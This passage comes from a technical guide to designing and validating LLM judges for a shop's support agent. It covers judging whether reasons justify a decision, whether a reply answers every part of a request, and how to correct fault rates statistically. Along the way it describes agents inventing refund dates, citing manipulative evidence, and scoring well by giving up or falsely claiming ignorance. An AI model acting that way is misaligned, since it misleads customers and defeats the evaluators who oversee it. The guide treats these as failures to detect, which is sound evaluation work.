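| Plausibly defensible | The rules are ambiguous but could support it | Accepting the return on day 29, with posting on day 33 |
| Indefensible | No rule authorises it | Accepting the return on day 50 |

In a sample of 19,899 decisions, the moderation model disagreed with the human moderators 6,760 times. The audit found the model's decision defensible in 5,449 of those cases (80.6%). That figure could be too high, because the judge was a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and a judge that makes up missing rules would find almost any decision defensible.

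A separate experiment shows more clearly what the ambiguity measure detects. O'Herlihy and Català audited the same 37,286 decisions with three versions of the same community rules that differed in specificity. More specific rules cut the share of decisions whose opposite was also defensible by 10.8 percentage points, while the share of decisions that were defensible stayed about the same.

This audit can't replace the justification test. It checks whether *some* argument from the rules supports the decision, so it would pass the loyalty reply on day 23. But its check on the opposite decision is still useful. On day 29, the shop's judge should return "policy unclear" and describe both readings so the shop can decide what its deadline means.

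The judge should answer "policy unclear" only when the rule that the stated reason depends on is unclear. If the agent had accepted the day-29 return because of the customer's loyalty, the reply would still fail, since loyalty doesn't justify accepting a return under either reading of the deadline.

### The explanation judge in *Loyal Agents*

*Loyal Agents* gives a good example of a prompt that checks reasons without grading the decision. In its tests, an agent makes a decision, such as whether to buy an insurance policy, and gives one to four reasons with citations. The agent reads both genuine evidence and material meant to manipulate it.

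The judge may use only the evidence cited for each reason, as described earlier, and the manipulative material doesn't count as support. The prompt also tells it not to evaluate the decision or whether the decision meets the user's goals. Each reason gets a score:

- 85 to 100 if the cited evidence fully establishes it
- 50 to 84 if the main point holds but the wording is too strong
- 1 to 49 if the evidence supports only a limited part
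- 0 if it is unsupported, contradicted or based on the manipulative material.

The judge works well for this task. Its scores on 60 replies closely matched those of four human annotators, with a weighted kappa of 0.83. The prompt's question also leaves out the decision, so a correct choice can't raise the score of a made-up reason.

But this tests the support for each reason, as the paper makes clear, and not whether the reasons together justify the decision. Code checks the decision separately by comparing it with the right answer. In training, the reward combines the two:

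R = −1 + 1.5D + 0.5F

where D is 1 for the right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and F is the average support for the reasons, from 0 to 1. If the loyalty reply cited the account record, it would have D = 1 and F = 1, and so would earn the highest possible reward.

The researchers sorted 100 replies from one of their trained models by hand:

| | Reasons well supported | Reasons poorly supported |
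|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 70 | 8 |
| Wrong decision | 19 | 3 |

Of the 22 wrong decisions, 19 came with well-supported reasons. In one case, the agent had to say whether the evidence supported a claim that outsiders had influenced a policy decision. It answered "Supported" because documents confirmed that the decision had used only authorised evidence. That reason was accurate, but it doesn't show any outside influence. The paper describes the error as treating relevant evidence as sufficient.

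The 70 replies with the right decision and good support may include unjustified ones too. *Loyal Agents* presents one insurance reply as a success. The user wanted a premium of at most $45 a month, a term of at least 18 months, cover for electronics and instruments, and a deductible under $500. The agent correctly chose to buy, but its only reason was the $38 premium. This reply fails the five-step test because the same reason would also support buying a $38 policy with a 12-month term, which the user had ruled out.

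#### Adding a question about sufficiency

Testing sufficiency takes a second question about the reasons as a group. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses one based on Toulmin's model. Its judge assesses whether a response's reasoning logically supports its recommendation, with an instruction not to reward or penalise the position the response takes. It returns a score from 1 to 5, but the shop needs a pass or fail. A criterion for the shop could read:

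| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Taken together, do the reasons in the reply justify the decision under the supplied policy? |
| Assume | The stated reasons are true. |
| Rule | For each reason, quote the policy clause that makes it count, or write "none". Do not use rules from general knowledge. |
| Pass | The reasons establish every condition on the supplied list, and the record triggers no exception. |
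| Fail | No stated reason establishes one of the conditions, or the record triggers an exception. |
| Ignore | Tone, length, and better reasons the agent could have given. |
| Policy unclear | The clause has two reasonable readings, and the reasons are enough under only one. Describe both. |
| No reason given | The reply states a decision without any reason. |

The last verdict lets the shop decide when a reason is needed. A customer may not need one when the shop accepts a return but will probably want one when it refuses.

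The list of conditions matters because a judge may not identify them without it. In a proof-grading example from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a judge given only the proof called it "essentially correct" and awarded 7 points. When also given a reference solution and a marking scheme, the judge found a critical logical flaw and awarded 1 point.

### Whether judges catch bad reasoning behind a right answer

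The clearest examples come from computer security. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that frees a piece of memory and then tries to read from it. A model correctly reported this type of bug but identified the wrong line as the cause. It relied on an out-of-date comment that wrongly suggested an earlier function freed the memory. An LLM judge relied on the same comment and accepted the explanation. A developer who followed that explanation could have changed code that wasn't broken and left the bug in place.

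Hu and colleagues had six models record their reasoning in fixed fields, such as where the program frees each piece of memory. They then used code to check most of the fields against the program. A right verdict was almost no evidence of sound reasoning, because the checks found faults about equally often whether the model's verdict was right or wrong. The difference was no more than 5 percentage points on any check. For example, 39% of the records in each group misstated how the program changed the memory's state.

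When the models explained themselves in ordinary prose, a judge that gave one overall assessment reported no error in 86.8% of the cases where the coded checks had found one. This figure probably overstates how much the judge missed, because the judge and the code examined different versions of the reasoning, and some of the coded faults were closer to bookkeeping errors, such as failing to list a variable. When given a checklist of the eight fault types, the judge reported too many faults. It reported missing steps in 76% to 97% of the explanations, depending on the model, while the code found them in 26%.

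In a test similar to the loyalty problem, Hu and colleagues inserted unsupported assumptions into records and asked judges to find them. GPT-4.1 caught between 20% and 47%, depending on the type of bug, and DeepSeek-V3 caught 41% to 55%. Mistral Large caught at least 90% of every type, and wrongly reported an assumption in at most 12% of records with other faults. Because the results varied so much between judges, a developer should test several before concluding that the task is too hard.

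Missing reasons seem to be harder to notice than false or contradictory ones. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked six models to find planted errors in reasoning about images:

| Planted error | Caught, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| A contradiction | 70–94% |
| A fabricated detail | 50–88% |
| A missing premise | 30–68% |

Three of the six were small open models, which probably explains some of the low scores. The order still gives the shop reason for caution, because a judge testing sufficiency has to notice what is missing.

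*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether models recognise bad reasoning they have written themselves. Each model had to give a right answer with a deliberately flawed explanation, then judge whether the explanation was valid. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.58, with GPT-4o scoring 1.00 and GPT-5 scoring −0.05. These scores don't show that GPT-4o is the better judge, because the test didn't check the explanations independently. GPT-4o may have written obvious flaws, and GPT-5 may have written subtle ones or failed to write any.

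Judges can do well when the right explanation is specific. In *Solver to System* (2026), models had to explain why a piece of simulation code was invalid, and an LLM judge assessed the explanations that came with correct verdicts. An expert reviewed 20 of them, a small sample, without seeing the judge's assessments. The two disagreed only twice on whether an explanation contained an incorrect claim, and the judge was stricter both times. Each piece of code had a particular defect for the explanation to name, and the list of conditions should help the shop's judge in a similar way.

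Asking the same judge again won't necessarily help. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof with a logical gap. A human grader gave the proof 5 points, but a model graded it 16 times and awarded 7 every time.

### Fluent and confident explanations

A judge also has to resist an explanation that merely sounds good. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested this with 500 factual questions. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 116 correctly and 384 incorrectly. Judges assessed each answer alone, then with the reasoning that had produced it. The published rates correspond to these counts:

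| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 191 | 329 | 18 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 117 | 110 | 13 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 173 | 90 | 10 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 110 | 29 | 11 | 51 |

Seeing the reasoning led the weakest judge to accept 138 more wrong answers. It led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reject 81 more wrong answers, but also 40 more right ones. Claude may have rejected some of those right answers because the reasoning behind them was bad. That would be a mistake in this study, where the question was only whether the answer was correct, but a justification judge should reject bad reasoning even when the answer is right. The study didn't label reasoning quality, so it can't show how often this happened.

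Stronger judges weren't immune either. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after reading the reasoning.

Tu and colleagues also made the reasoning less fluent by adding four true but irrelevant facts, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Putting these facts at the start cut the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers hadn't changed. Putting them at the end cut it only to 39.2%. The judges in this study had to give a verdict without reasoning first, and all of them are old models, so a current one might do better.

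There is less evidence about confidence. Henselmans and colleagues found that defences scoring low for sufficiency contained more hedging, while length made little difference. The correlation doesn't show whether models hedge more when their argument is weak or judges mark arguments down for sounding unsure. Penalising hedging would be a problem, because "we can probably accept them" is the more honest reply when the deadline is ambiguous.

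The shop could reduce the influence of tone by giving the judge only the decision and the reasons, in plain words. The loyalty reply would become "Decision: accept the return. Reason: customer for six years." None of these studies tested this, and the rewriting could drop an important detail, so the shop should compare the verdicts with those on the original replies. The shop can also test the judge on warm, hesitant and legalistic versions of the loyalty reply. The reason is equally bad in all three, so the judge should fail them all.

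## Judging whether the reply answers the request

The reply with no payment date passes both judges described so far, but it answers only one of the customer's two questions. Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, a guide from a maker of evaluation software, calls this kind of non-answer the most common failure in support chatbots, ahead of wrong facts.

Responsiveness is easy to confuse with three other properties:

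| Property | Question | "Tomorrow" reply | Reply with no payment date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Does the reply address every part of the request? | Yes | No |
| Truth | Is what it says correct? | Probably not | Yes |
| Task success | Did the agent refund $102? | Yes | Yes |
| Helpfulness | Did it serve the customer well overall? | Readers would differ | Readers would differ |

Helpfulness is the broadest of these criteria. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes the prompts behind its ready-made judges. One set, *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5*, uses a single helpfulness score to cover whether the reply solves the task, suits the audience, is concise and anticipates needs.

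### What the judge reads

The judge usually needs only the conversation and the reply, because they are all the customer sees. The conversation has to include the earlier turns, since a question can refer back to them. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) quotes an interview question, "how does that change Finland's place in the world?" A judge can't tell whether a reply answers this question without knowing what "that" refers to.

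Sometimes the user asks for something outside the reply itself, such as a file. *FDE-Bench* (2026) gives agents business requests and counts a task as complete only when the files exist in the working directory. If a customer asks the shop for a return label, the evidence base should include the attachment, or code should check that the attachment exists.

Responsiveness is harder to judge when an agent reports that it couldn't do something. If the criterion excuses the agent only when the information really was missing, the judge needs the record to check that. It's simpler for the responsiveness judge to note that the agent declined and gave a reason, and for the faithfulness judge to check whether the reported failure happened.

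### Splitting the request into parts

Suppose the customer's exact words were "Can I return these headphones now that I've opened them, and when will I get my money back?" The judge can then work through five steps:

1. List the parts of the request. Each should be useful to the customer even without the others.
2. Attach the constraints on each part, including any from earlier turns.
3. Quote the words in the reply that address each part.
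4. Mark each part as answered, partly answered, not answered, or declined with a reason.
5. Pass the reply if every part is answered. Fail it if any part is only partly answered or not answered. Otherwise return "declined".

It's best to make the list in a separate call, before the judge reads the reply. Otherwise the judge may leave out items that the agent didn't answer.

For the first step, Yue and colleagues have useful rules in the same judge prompt that defines faithfulness. They count "deliverables", meaning the outputs or actions that the user requested:

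| Rule | At the headphones shop |
|---|---|
| Count each output or action that is usable by itself. | The return and the payment date are two parts. |
| Don't split details that together define one output. | "Opened" is a constraint on the first part, not a third part. |
| Don't merge outputs that the user requested separately. | A clear yes about the return doesn't cover the payment date. |
| A defect affects only its own deliverable. | A vague date doesn't undo the clear yes. |
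| Harmless extra context doesn't count against the answer. | The sentence about the 15% fee is fine. |

The three verdicts work as they do for faithfulness. The reply that omits the payment date completes exactly half of its deliverables, so it gets "partial". In training, that verdict earns no more credit than answering neither question.

Code can't reliably split a message into requests. *EffGen* (2026) estimates the number of requirements in a task by counting question marks, semicolons, list items and the word "and". The headphones message has one question mark and one "and", so the count is correctly two. But "I bought headphones and a case. Can I return the case?" also gets two, though it contains only one request. The count may be good enough for deciding whether to break up a task, which is how *EffGen* uses it, but a judge that used it would look for an answer to a second request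 that the user didn't make.

#### Constraints from earlier turns

Suppose the customer had mentioned two messages earlier that the card they paid with was now closed. The reply "The money will reach your card within 10 working days" would then only partly answer the second question, but a judge that read only the last message would pass it.

The list can also get shorter during a conversation, because the customer may drop a request or the agent may have answered one part in an earlier message. When a run has several turns, the judge should therefore look for the answer in all the agent's messages, not only the final reply.

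### The four replies

| Reply | Can the headphones go back? | When will the money arrive? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | "Yes, you can return the headphones." | "within 10 working days" | Pass |
| Unfaithful | The same | "tomorrow" | Pass |
| Unjustified | The same | "within 10 working days" | Pass |
| Unresponsive | The same | Nothing to quote | Fail |

A lenient judge might give the last reply some credit on the second question, since "I have refunded $102" implies that the money is on its way. The customer already expected the money and wanted to know when it would arrive. Requiring the judge to quote what the reply says about timing should prevent this mistake.

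Yue and colleagues' judge would give different verdicts, because its prompt requires each deliverable to be correct as well as present. An unsupported date leaves its deliverable incomplete, so the "tomorrow" reply and the reply with no date would both get "partial". That makes sense for a training reward, but the shop couldn't tell from the verdicts whether its agent tends to invent dates or forget them. Because the prompt also covers correctness, the judge's 89% agreement with human labels, on 100 runs, is for a broader question than responsiveness.

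### An honest reply that delivers nothing

Suppose the policy search times out and the agent writes, "The search failed, so I have no answer." The faithfulness judge should pass this reply because the record shows the failed search, and the justification judge has no decision to assess. Only the responsiveness judge can flag that the customer's question is still unanswered.

Without that third verdict, an agent could score very well by giving up. Some published prompts make this very easy. An older set, AWS's *Anthropic Claude 3.5 Haiku*, requires the faithfulness judge to label an evasive response as faithful and the instruction-following judge to pass a purely evasive one.

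Yue and colleagues take the opposite approach to completion. An agent that reports a failed call may be faithful, but it earns no credit for the deliverable. They can be this strict partly because their tasks are meant to be completable, which isn't true of everything customers request. When the shop combines the verdicts, it can decide how heavily to count an honest failure.

### Rules to set in advance

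An agent that has just read the policy with the 10-day limit might still end its reply with "I don't have enough information to say when the money will arrive". In the Opus 4.5 prompts, AWS instructs the completeness judge to treat this statement as a complete answer whether or not it is true. Under AWS's older Haiku prompts, the verdict depends on whether the information was available, so the reply is incomplete. Yue and colleagues would mark the date as not delivered whether or not the information was available. The Opus rule seems a bad one for judging agents, because an agent can always pass by claiming ignorance.

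The shop has to choose its own rules before it runs the judge. These would suit it:

| Case | Example | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "No" is the answer | "No, the return window has closed." | Answered |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't move the refund to another card, because our policy doesn't allow it." | Declined with a reason |
| Refusal without a reason | "I can't help with that." | Not answered |
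| Necessary question | "You have ordered two pairs. Which one do you mean?" | Declined with a reason |
| Unnecessary question | "Could you tell me more about your request?" | Not answered |
| False premise | Asked about a second refund: "There is only one refund, and it will arrive within 10 working days." | Answered |
| Buried answer | The date is in the fourth of six paragraphs | Answered |

#### Refusals

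A "no" that answers a question needs a different mark from a "no" that refuses a request. If a customer asks *whether* the headphones can be returned, "no" is an answer, but if they ask the agent to *take* the headphones back, it is a refusal because they don't get what they wanted. Yue and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They accept a negative result as complete only when the user explicitly asked whether something exists or is available, and the evidence is conclusive.

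"Declined with a reason" is neither a pass nor a fail. The other two judges can check whether the reason is true and whether the policy supports it. AWS's older set also detects refusals with a separate prompt, which doesn't count an irrelevant reply as a refusal unless it openly refuses. The shop should do the same and mark a reply that changes the subject as "not answered".

#### Clarifying questions

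*Omni-IO Skills* (2026), a set of instructions for agents that produce documents and media, allows a clarifying question only if the ambiguity would materially affect the scope, cost or intended use. A judge can use the same test to decide whether an agent should have asked. If the customer ordered two pairs of headphones on different dates, one pair may be past the return window, so the agent has to ask. If both pairs came in the same parcel at the same price, the answer may be the same for both, in which case the question would only delay the customer.

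#### False premises

If a customer asks when their second refund will arrive but there is only one refund, the reply can't answer the question as asked. Correcting the mistake counts as addressing the question, as long as the reply also covers what the customer evidently wants to know. The responsiveness judge doesn't have the record, so it can't check whether the premise is false. It should mark that part of the request as answered and leave the correction for the faithfulness judge to check.

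#### Implied requests

Implied requests are the hardest to limit. AWS's completeness prompt requires the judge to verify that a customer-service reply provides "all necessary information". A judge with that instruction could fail even the good reply about the headphones, because it doesn't explain how to send them back, which the customer didn't ask but needs to know to return them.

This may well be a real gap in the reply, but the shop should decide that. *Omni-IO Skills* has a sensible default for agents, which is to choose the smallest conventional set of outputs that meets the user's objective. The shop can give the judge a short list of rules, such as "a reply that accepts a return must explain how to send the item back". Something counts as a part only if the customer requested it or the list includes it.

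#### Buried answers

Sources disagree about whether padding should count against a reply. The RAGAS definition described below penalises redundant information, while Yue and colleagues ignore harmless extras. For the shop, a part of the request counts as answered if the judge can quote the answer and nothing else in the reply contradicts it. Code can enforce a word limit separately. If answers are still hard to find in short replies, the shop can add a criterion about where the answer appears.

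### The older method of comparing questions

Many existing tools measure something called answer relevance, which comes from Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *RAGAS*. They define it much like responsiveness, ignoring whether the answer is true, but measure it indirectly:

1. A language model reads the answer and writes *n* questions that it could be answering.
2. An embedding model converts each of these, and the original question, into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
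3. Code computes the cosine similarity between each generated question and the original. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower the further apart they are.
4. The score is the average.

With q for the original question and q_i for the generated ones, that is

relevance = (1/n) Σ sim(q, q_i)

You should be able to reconstruct the question from a good answer. In the documentation for a later version of Ragas, the *Response Relevancy* metric generates questions from the answer, three by default, and compares them with the original question. The documentation's example of a poor answer is "France is in western Europe", when the question asked where France is and what its capital is. The generated questions would all be about location, so they would match only half of the original.

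The trouble is that an evasion can repeat the question. Suppose the headphones agent writes, "Whether you can return opened headphones, and when you get your money back, depends on several things." This gives no answer to either question, but a model would probably generate something like "What determines whether I can return opened headphones and when I get my money back?" That is very close to the customer's own message. The sound reply contains more, so its generated questions may be further away. With similarities invented to show the arithmetic:

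| Reply | Generated questions are about | Similarities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | What the return and the payment date depend on (three versions) | 0.92, 0.90, 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Sound | The return, the $18 fee, the payment date | 0.88, 0.70, 0.82 | 0.80 |

Later versions try to catch this. GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy* reproduces a prompt that also has the model flag answers that are "evasive, vague, or ambiguous", with "I don't know" as an example. According to NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, which copies the method's logic, the score drops to 0 only if *all* the generations carry the flag, so an evasive answer keeps its high score if the model misses the evasion once in three tries. The flag is also little help with partial answers. The reply with no payment date is clear about the return, so only the similarity score could reveal the omission.

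The original evidence for the indirect method was modest. Es and colleagues paired ordinary answers with deliberately incomplete ones, using questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. Their method preferred the same answer as the human annotators 78% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other about 90% of the time. Asking ChatGPT to score the answers directly did no better than chance (52%), so the indirect method was an improvement in 2023. Today's models are much better at direct judgments, so that reason for using the indirect method has largely gone.

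Later tests provide little support for answer relevance. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) found it unsuitable as a reliable metric and questioned the use of cosine similarity. *ragR* (2026) reports average scores close to people's, but in two of its three experiments the annotators had rated every answer fully relevant. Those two experiments could show whether the metric wrongly marks down relevant answers, but not whether it detects evasive ones.

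### Evasive answers in political interviews

The best recent evidence on spotting evasions comes from politics. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, ran a competition to classify answers from interviews with US presidents. ChatGPT first split questions with several parts into separate pairs of question and answer. Human annotators then checked the pairs against the full interview, added any that were missing and gave each pair one of nine labels. The labels fall into three groups, and all of them could apply to the question of when the customer's money will arrive:

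| Group | Label | An equivalent at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "Within 10 working days." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "You'll see it on your April statement." |
| Ambivalent | General | "We process all refunds as fast as we can." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "It won't be today." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "Refund times matter to us, which is why we built a new app." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Thank you for shopping with us." |
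| Clear non-reply | Declining | "I can't discuss payment dates." |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "I don't know." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Which refund do you mean?" |

On 237 new pairs, the best system reached a macro-F1 of 0.89 for the three groups and 0.68 for the nine labels. The runners-up scored 0.85 and 0.61. For the nine labels, the best system only matched the baseline, an older Llama model trained on the task. These scores are somewhat generous, because a system got credit for matching any one of the annotators.

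The five leading systems on the three groups all used large language models with elaborate prompts. Among the prompting methods, plain instructions without examples did worst. The winning system first chose one of the nine labels, then derived the group from it. This fits the advice to mark each part before giving an overall verdict, but the system differed from the others in many ways, so this method may not be why it won.

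Another strong system, described in *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), used GPT-5.2 and a check that the shop could use almost unchanged. The model identifies the specific information requested, then decides whether the answer provides it. The system then rechecks the less confident verdicts, looking for ambiguity in answers labelled clear and for directness in answers labelled ambivalent.

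The shop shouldn't borrow the rest of that prompt, which warns the model that politicians are skilled at seeming to answer. The warning suits the political data, since *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that 59% of the training answers were ambivalent. A support agent should answer most questions, so a similar warning would probably produce many false alarms.

#### Where people disagree

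People find some of these distinctions easy and others hard. Thomas and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators on 317 pairs:

| Distinction | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Clear reply or clear non-reply | 0.97 |
| Clear reply or ambivalent | 0.71 |
| Clear non-reply or ambivalent | 0.65 |
| General or implicit | 0.43 |

The low figure in the last row is understandable, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a reply answers the question. The prompt in *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) includes an example in which someone asks a politician, "Do you support the bill?" and the politician replies, "I've always stood with working families on this issue." The prompt treats this as implied support, but another reader could reasonably call it a platitude. *Duluth* found that its model had the most trouble telling ambivalent answers from clear ones, and that people disagreed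 over the same distinction.

The shop's judge should therefore do well when part of the request gets no answer, as with the missing payment date. It will do worse on vague answers. Splitting the request doesn't remove that problem, because the annotators disagreed even though the interview questions had already been split. "Soon", "shortly" and "as fast as we can" would be good borderline examples for the criterion.

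## Testing the judges and combining their verdicts

The shop now has a judge for each property, but it doesn't know how often each judge is wrong. It can find out by having people label some of the same runs. It can then use the error rates to estimate how many replies are really faulty and to decide which verdicts should stop a reply from going out.

### Labelling runs for the test

This procedure tests one judge, so the shop has to repeat it for all three:

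1. Collect 100 to 200 runs, some at random and some chosen because they may contain rare faults.
2. Have two people label each run separately for the judge's one property, using its criterion and evidence base.
3. Measure how often they agree, then resolve the disagreements.
4. Split the runs into a few examples for the prompt, a development set and a test set.
5. Revise the judge's prompt until it does well on the development set.
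6. Run the judge on the test set once, and report its recall and false-alarm rate.

The site hamel.dev suggests keeping 10% to 20% of the labelled runs as possible prompt examples and dividing the rest equally between the development and test sets, each with 30 to 50 faulty runs and 30 to 50 sound ones if possible.

Random sampling won't supply that many faulty runs. If 5% of replies are unfaithful, 200 random runs will contain about ten. The shop can search for more, for example among replies that give a payment date although the agent never opened the policy. It can also plant faults by changing "within 10 working days" to "tomorrow" in sound replies. Each altered reply should go in the same set as its original, so that the test set has no near-copies of development runs. Planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones, as they were in Mohammadi's support-desk test, so the shop should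 report recall on each kind separately.

The test set shouldn't draw all its faulty runs from those the judge flagged, because that would leave out every fault the judge missed. It should also record which runs were picked at random, since only those show how common the faults are.

The labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its own labelling form displayed the verdict, which biased people towards agreeing with it. The labellers should see the same evidence as the judge, though, because otherwise they would be answering a different question. Labels based on that evidence can't show that it is too narrow, so someone should also read the full records of perhaps 20 runs and look for faults that don't appear in the judge's evidence.

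If a poor test result leads the shop to change the prompt, those runs have become development data. The next test needs new ones.

#### When the two people disagree

Low agreement usually means the criterion needs work. Kappa shows this better than raw agreement when faults are rare. If two people each mark 6 of 100 replies as faulty and only one reply is on both lists, they agree on 90% of the replies, but kappa is only 0.11.

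The shop should go through the disagreements and ask which words in the criterion led to each label. If one person missed a line in the policy, that person's label is wrong and the criterion may be fine. If both read everything correctly and still disagree, the shop should add the reply as another borderline example. The two people then relabel any runs the change affects. If they still disagree, whoever is responsible for the policy decides and writes down why.

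Agreement on these runs will now look better because the two people have discussed them, so they should label some new ones. If agreement is still low, the shop should narrow the question or leave it to a person.

hamel.dev recommends a single expert labeller for most small and medium-sized companies. This avoids arguments, but one person's labels can't show that the wording is ambiguous, so it's still worth having a second person label a sample. Their agreement also gives the judge a realistic target. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* recommends aiming for the level at which people agree with each other.

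### Correcting the fault rate

Suppose the faithfulness judge caught 32 of 40 faulty runs in its test, a recall of 0.80, and passed 38 of 40 sound ones, a specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate) of 0.95. It then flags 12% of the 1,000 runs from the past month.

Some of those flags are right and some are false alarms. If f is the true share of faulty runs,

flag rate = recall × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f)

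Solving for f gives

f = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

= (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3%

So about 93 of the 1,000 runs are faulty. The judge catches 75 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the other 907, which adds up to its 120 flags.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that it still works if faults are more or less common in the labelled runs than in the month's runs, as long as the judge's recall and specificity are the same in both, so the shop can fill its test set with rare faults.

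#### An interval for the corrected rate

The 9.3% depends on just 80 labelled runs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues estimate its variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − f)² s(1 − s)/m_s + f² r(1 − r)/m_f] / (r + s − 1)²

where p is the flag rate among n judged runs, s is the specificity measured on m_s sound runs, and r is the recall measured on m_f faulty runs. The three terms on top are the uncertainty in the flag rate, the specificity and the recall. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors (the square root of the variance) either side of the estimate. With their adjustments for small samples, the shop's intervals come to:

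| Runs judged | Sound runs labelled | Faulty runs labelled | 95% interval for the fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 0% to 17% |
| 10,000 | 40 | 40 | 0% to 16% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 4% to 14% |

With 40 labelled sound runs, the shop can't rule out that nearly all the flags are false alarms. Judging ten times as many runs barely helps. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that more verdicts can't remove the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Labelling another 160 sound runs helps far more, because most of the month's runs are sound and a small error in the estimated specificity therefore changes the result a lot. Under Lee, Zeng and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels, the shop would label about 3.7 sound runs for every faulty one.

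The formula treats the runs as independent, which they may not be if some customers write in many times. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a method that allows for this. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. In an earlier test, it had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers drew a new random set of papers 10,000 times, each time simulating new test results and recalculating the corrected rate, and took the middle 95% of the corrected rates as the interval. The shop could do the same by drawing customers instead of papers.

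#### When the correction fails

The correction becomes unreliable when the judge can barely distinguish faulty runs from sound ones. With a recall of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.80, the correction's denominator (recall plus specificity minus one) is 0.10, so a one-point error in the flag rate changes the corrected estimate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting this denominator, known as Youden's J, with its own interval. When it is low, a different formula may help a little, but the evidence usually supports only a weaker claim.

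The formula also fails if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. When the flag rate is zero, the formula returns zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is.

The most serious problem is using error rates from one set of runs to correct another. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) measured judges' error rates on a full test set and used them to correct accuracy figures that included easier subsets. Of the 35 corrected figures, 30 were above 100%. Readers can tell that those figures are wrong, but the same mistake can also produce a believable one. Error rates can vary a lot between data sources. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge was wrong on 2.3% of the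 film items and 21.8% of the Amazon items.

Differences in how agents work add to the problem. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges of web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of runs, but 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but an agent that takes more steps could look worse than it is, even after a correction based on another agent's runs.

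Ameur and colleagues then simulated four agents and corrected their scores with the same pair of error rates. The corrected scores were off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 trials.

#### Checking a random sample instead

A safer method is to have people label a random sample of the runs being evaluated. Suppose they label 200 of the month's 1,000 runs. The judge flags 24 of those 200 and the people find 18 faulty, so the judge's rate in the sample is 3 points too high. Subtracting 3 points from its rate of 12% across all 1,000 runs gives an estimate of 9%. This works even if the judge's error rates have changed since its last test, because the labels come from the current runs.

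Ameur and colleagues use a more general version that can check some kinds of run more often than others. It weights each labelled run by one divided by its chance of selection. In the simulation with four agents, it was off by less than 0.3 points on average for every agent.

The shop should decide the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the interval looks good makes the interval unreliable. In 200 simulated audits, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. It contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. They also give a type of interval designed for constant checking, which did so in 99.5% of the audits but is wider.

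### Precision when faults are rare

The people who review flagged replies need to know how many of the flags are right. This is the judge's precision:

precision = recall × f / (recall × f + false-alarm rate × (1 − f))

Mohammadi works this out for the step-checking judge, which had a recall of 0.857 and flagged none of 100 sound runs. As the earlier section noted, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs are faulty, 10,000 runs would give:

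| | No false alarms | 3.6% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs flagged (of 500) | 428 | 428 |
| Sound runs flagged (of 9,500) | 0 | about 344 |
| Precision | 1.00 | about 0.55 |

A judge that raises no false alarms on 100 sound runs could therefore still be wrong almost half the time when it flags a run. Lowering the upper limit on its false-alarm rate to 0.5% would take about 740 sound runs without a false alarm. Precision would then be at least 0.90, if recall stayed the same.

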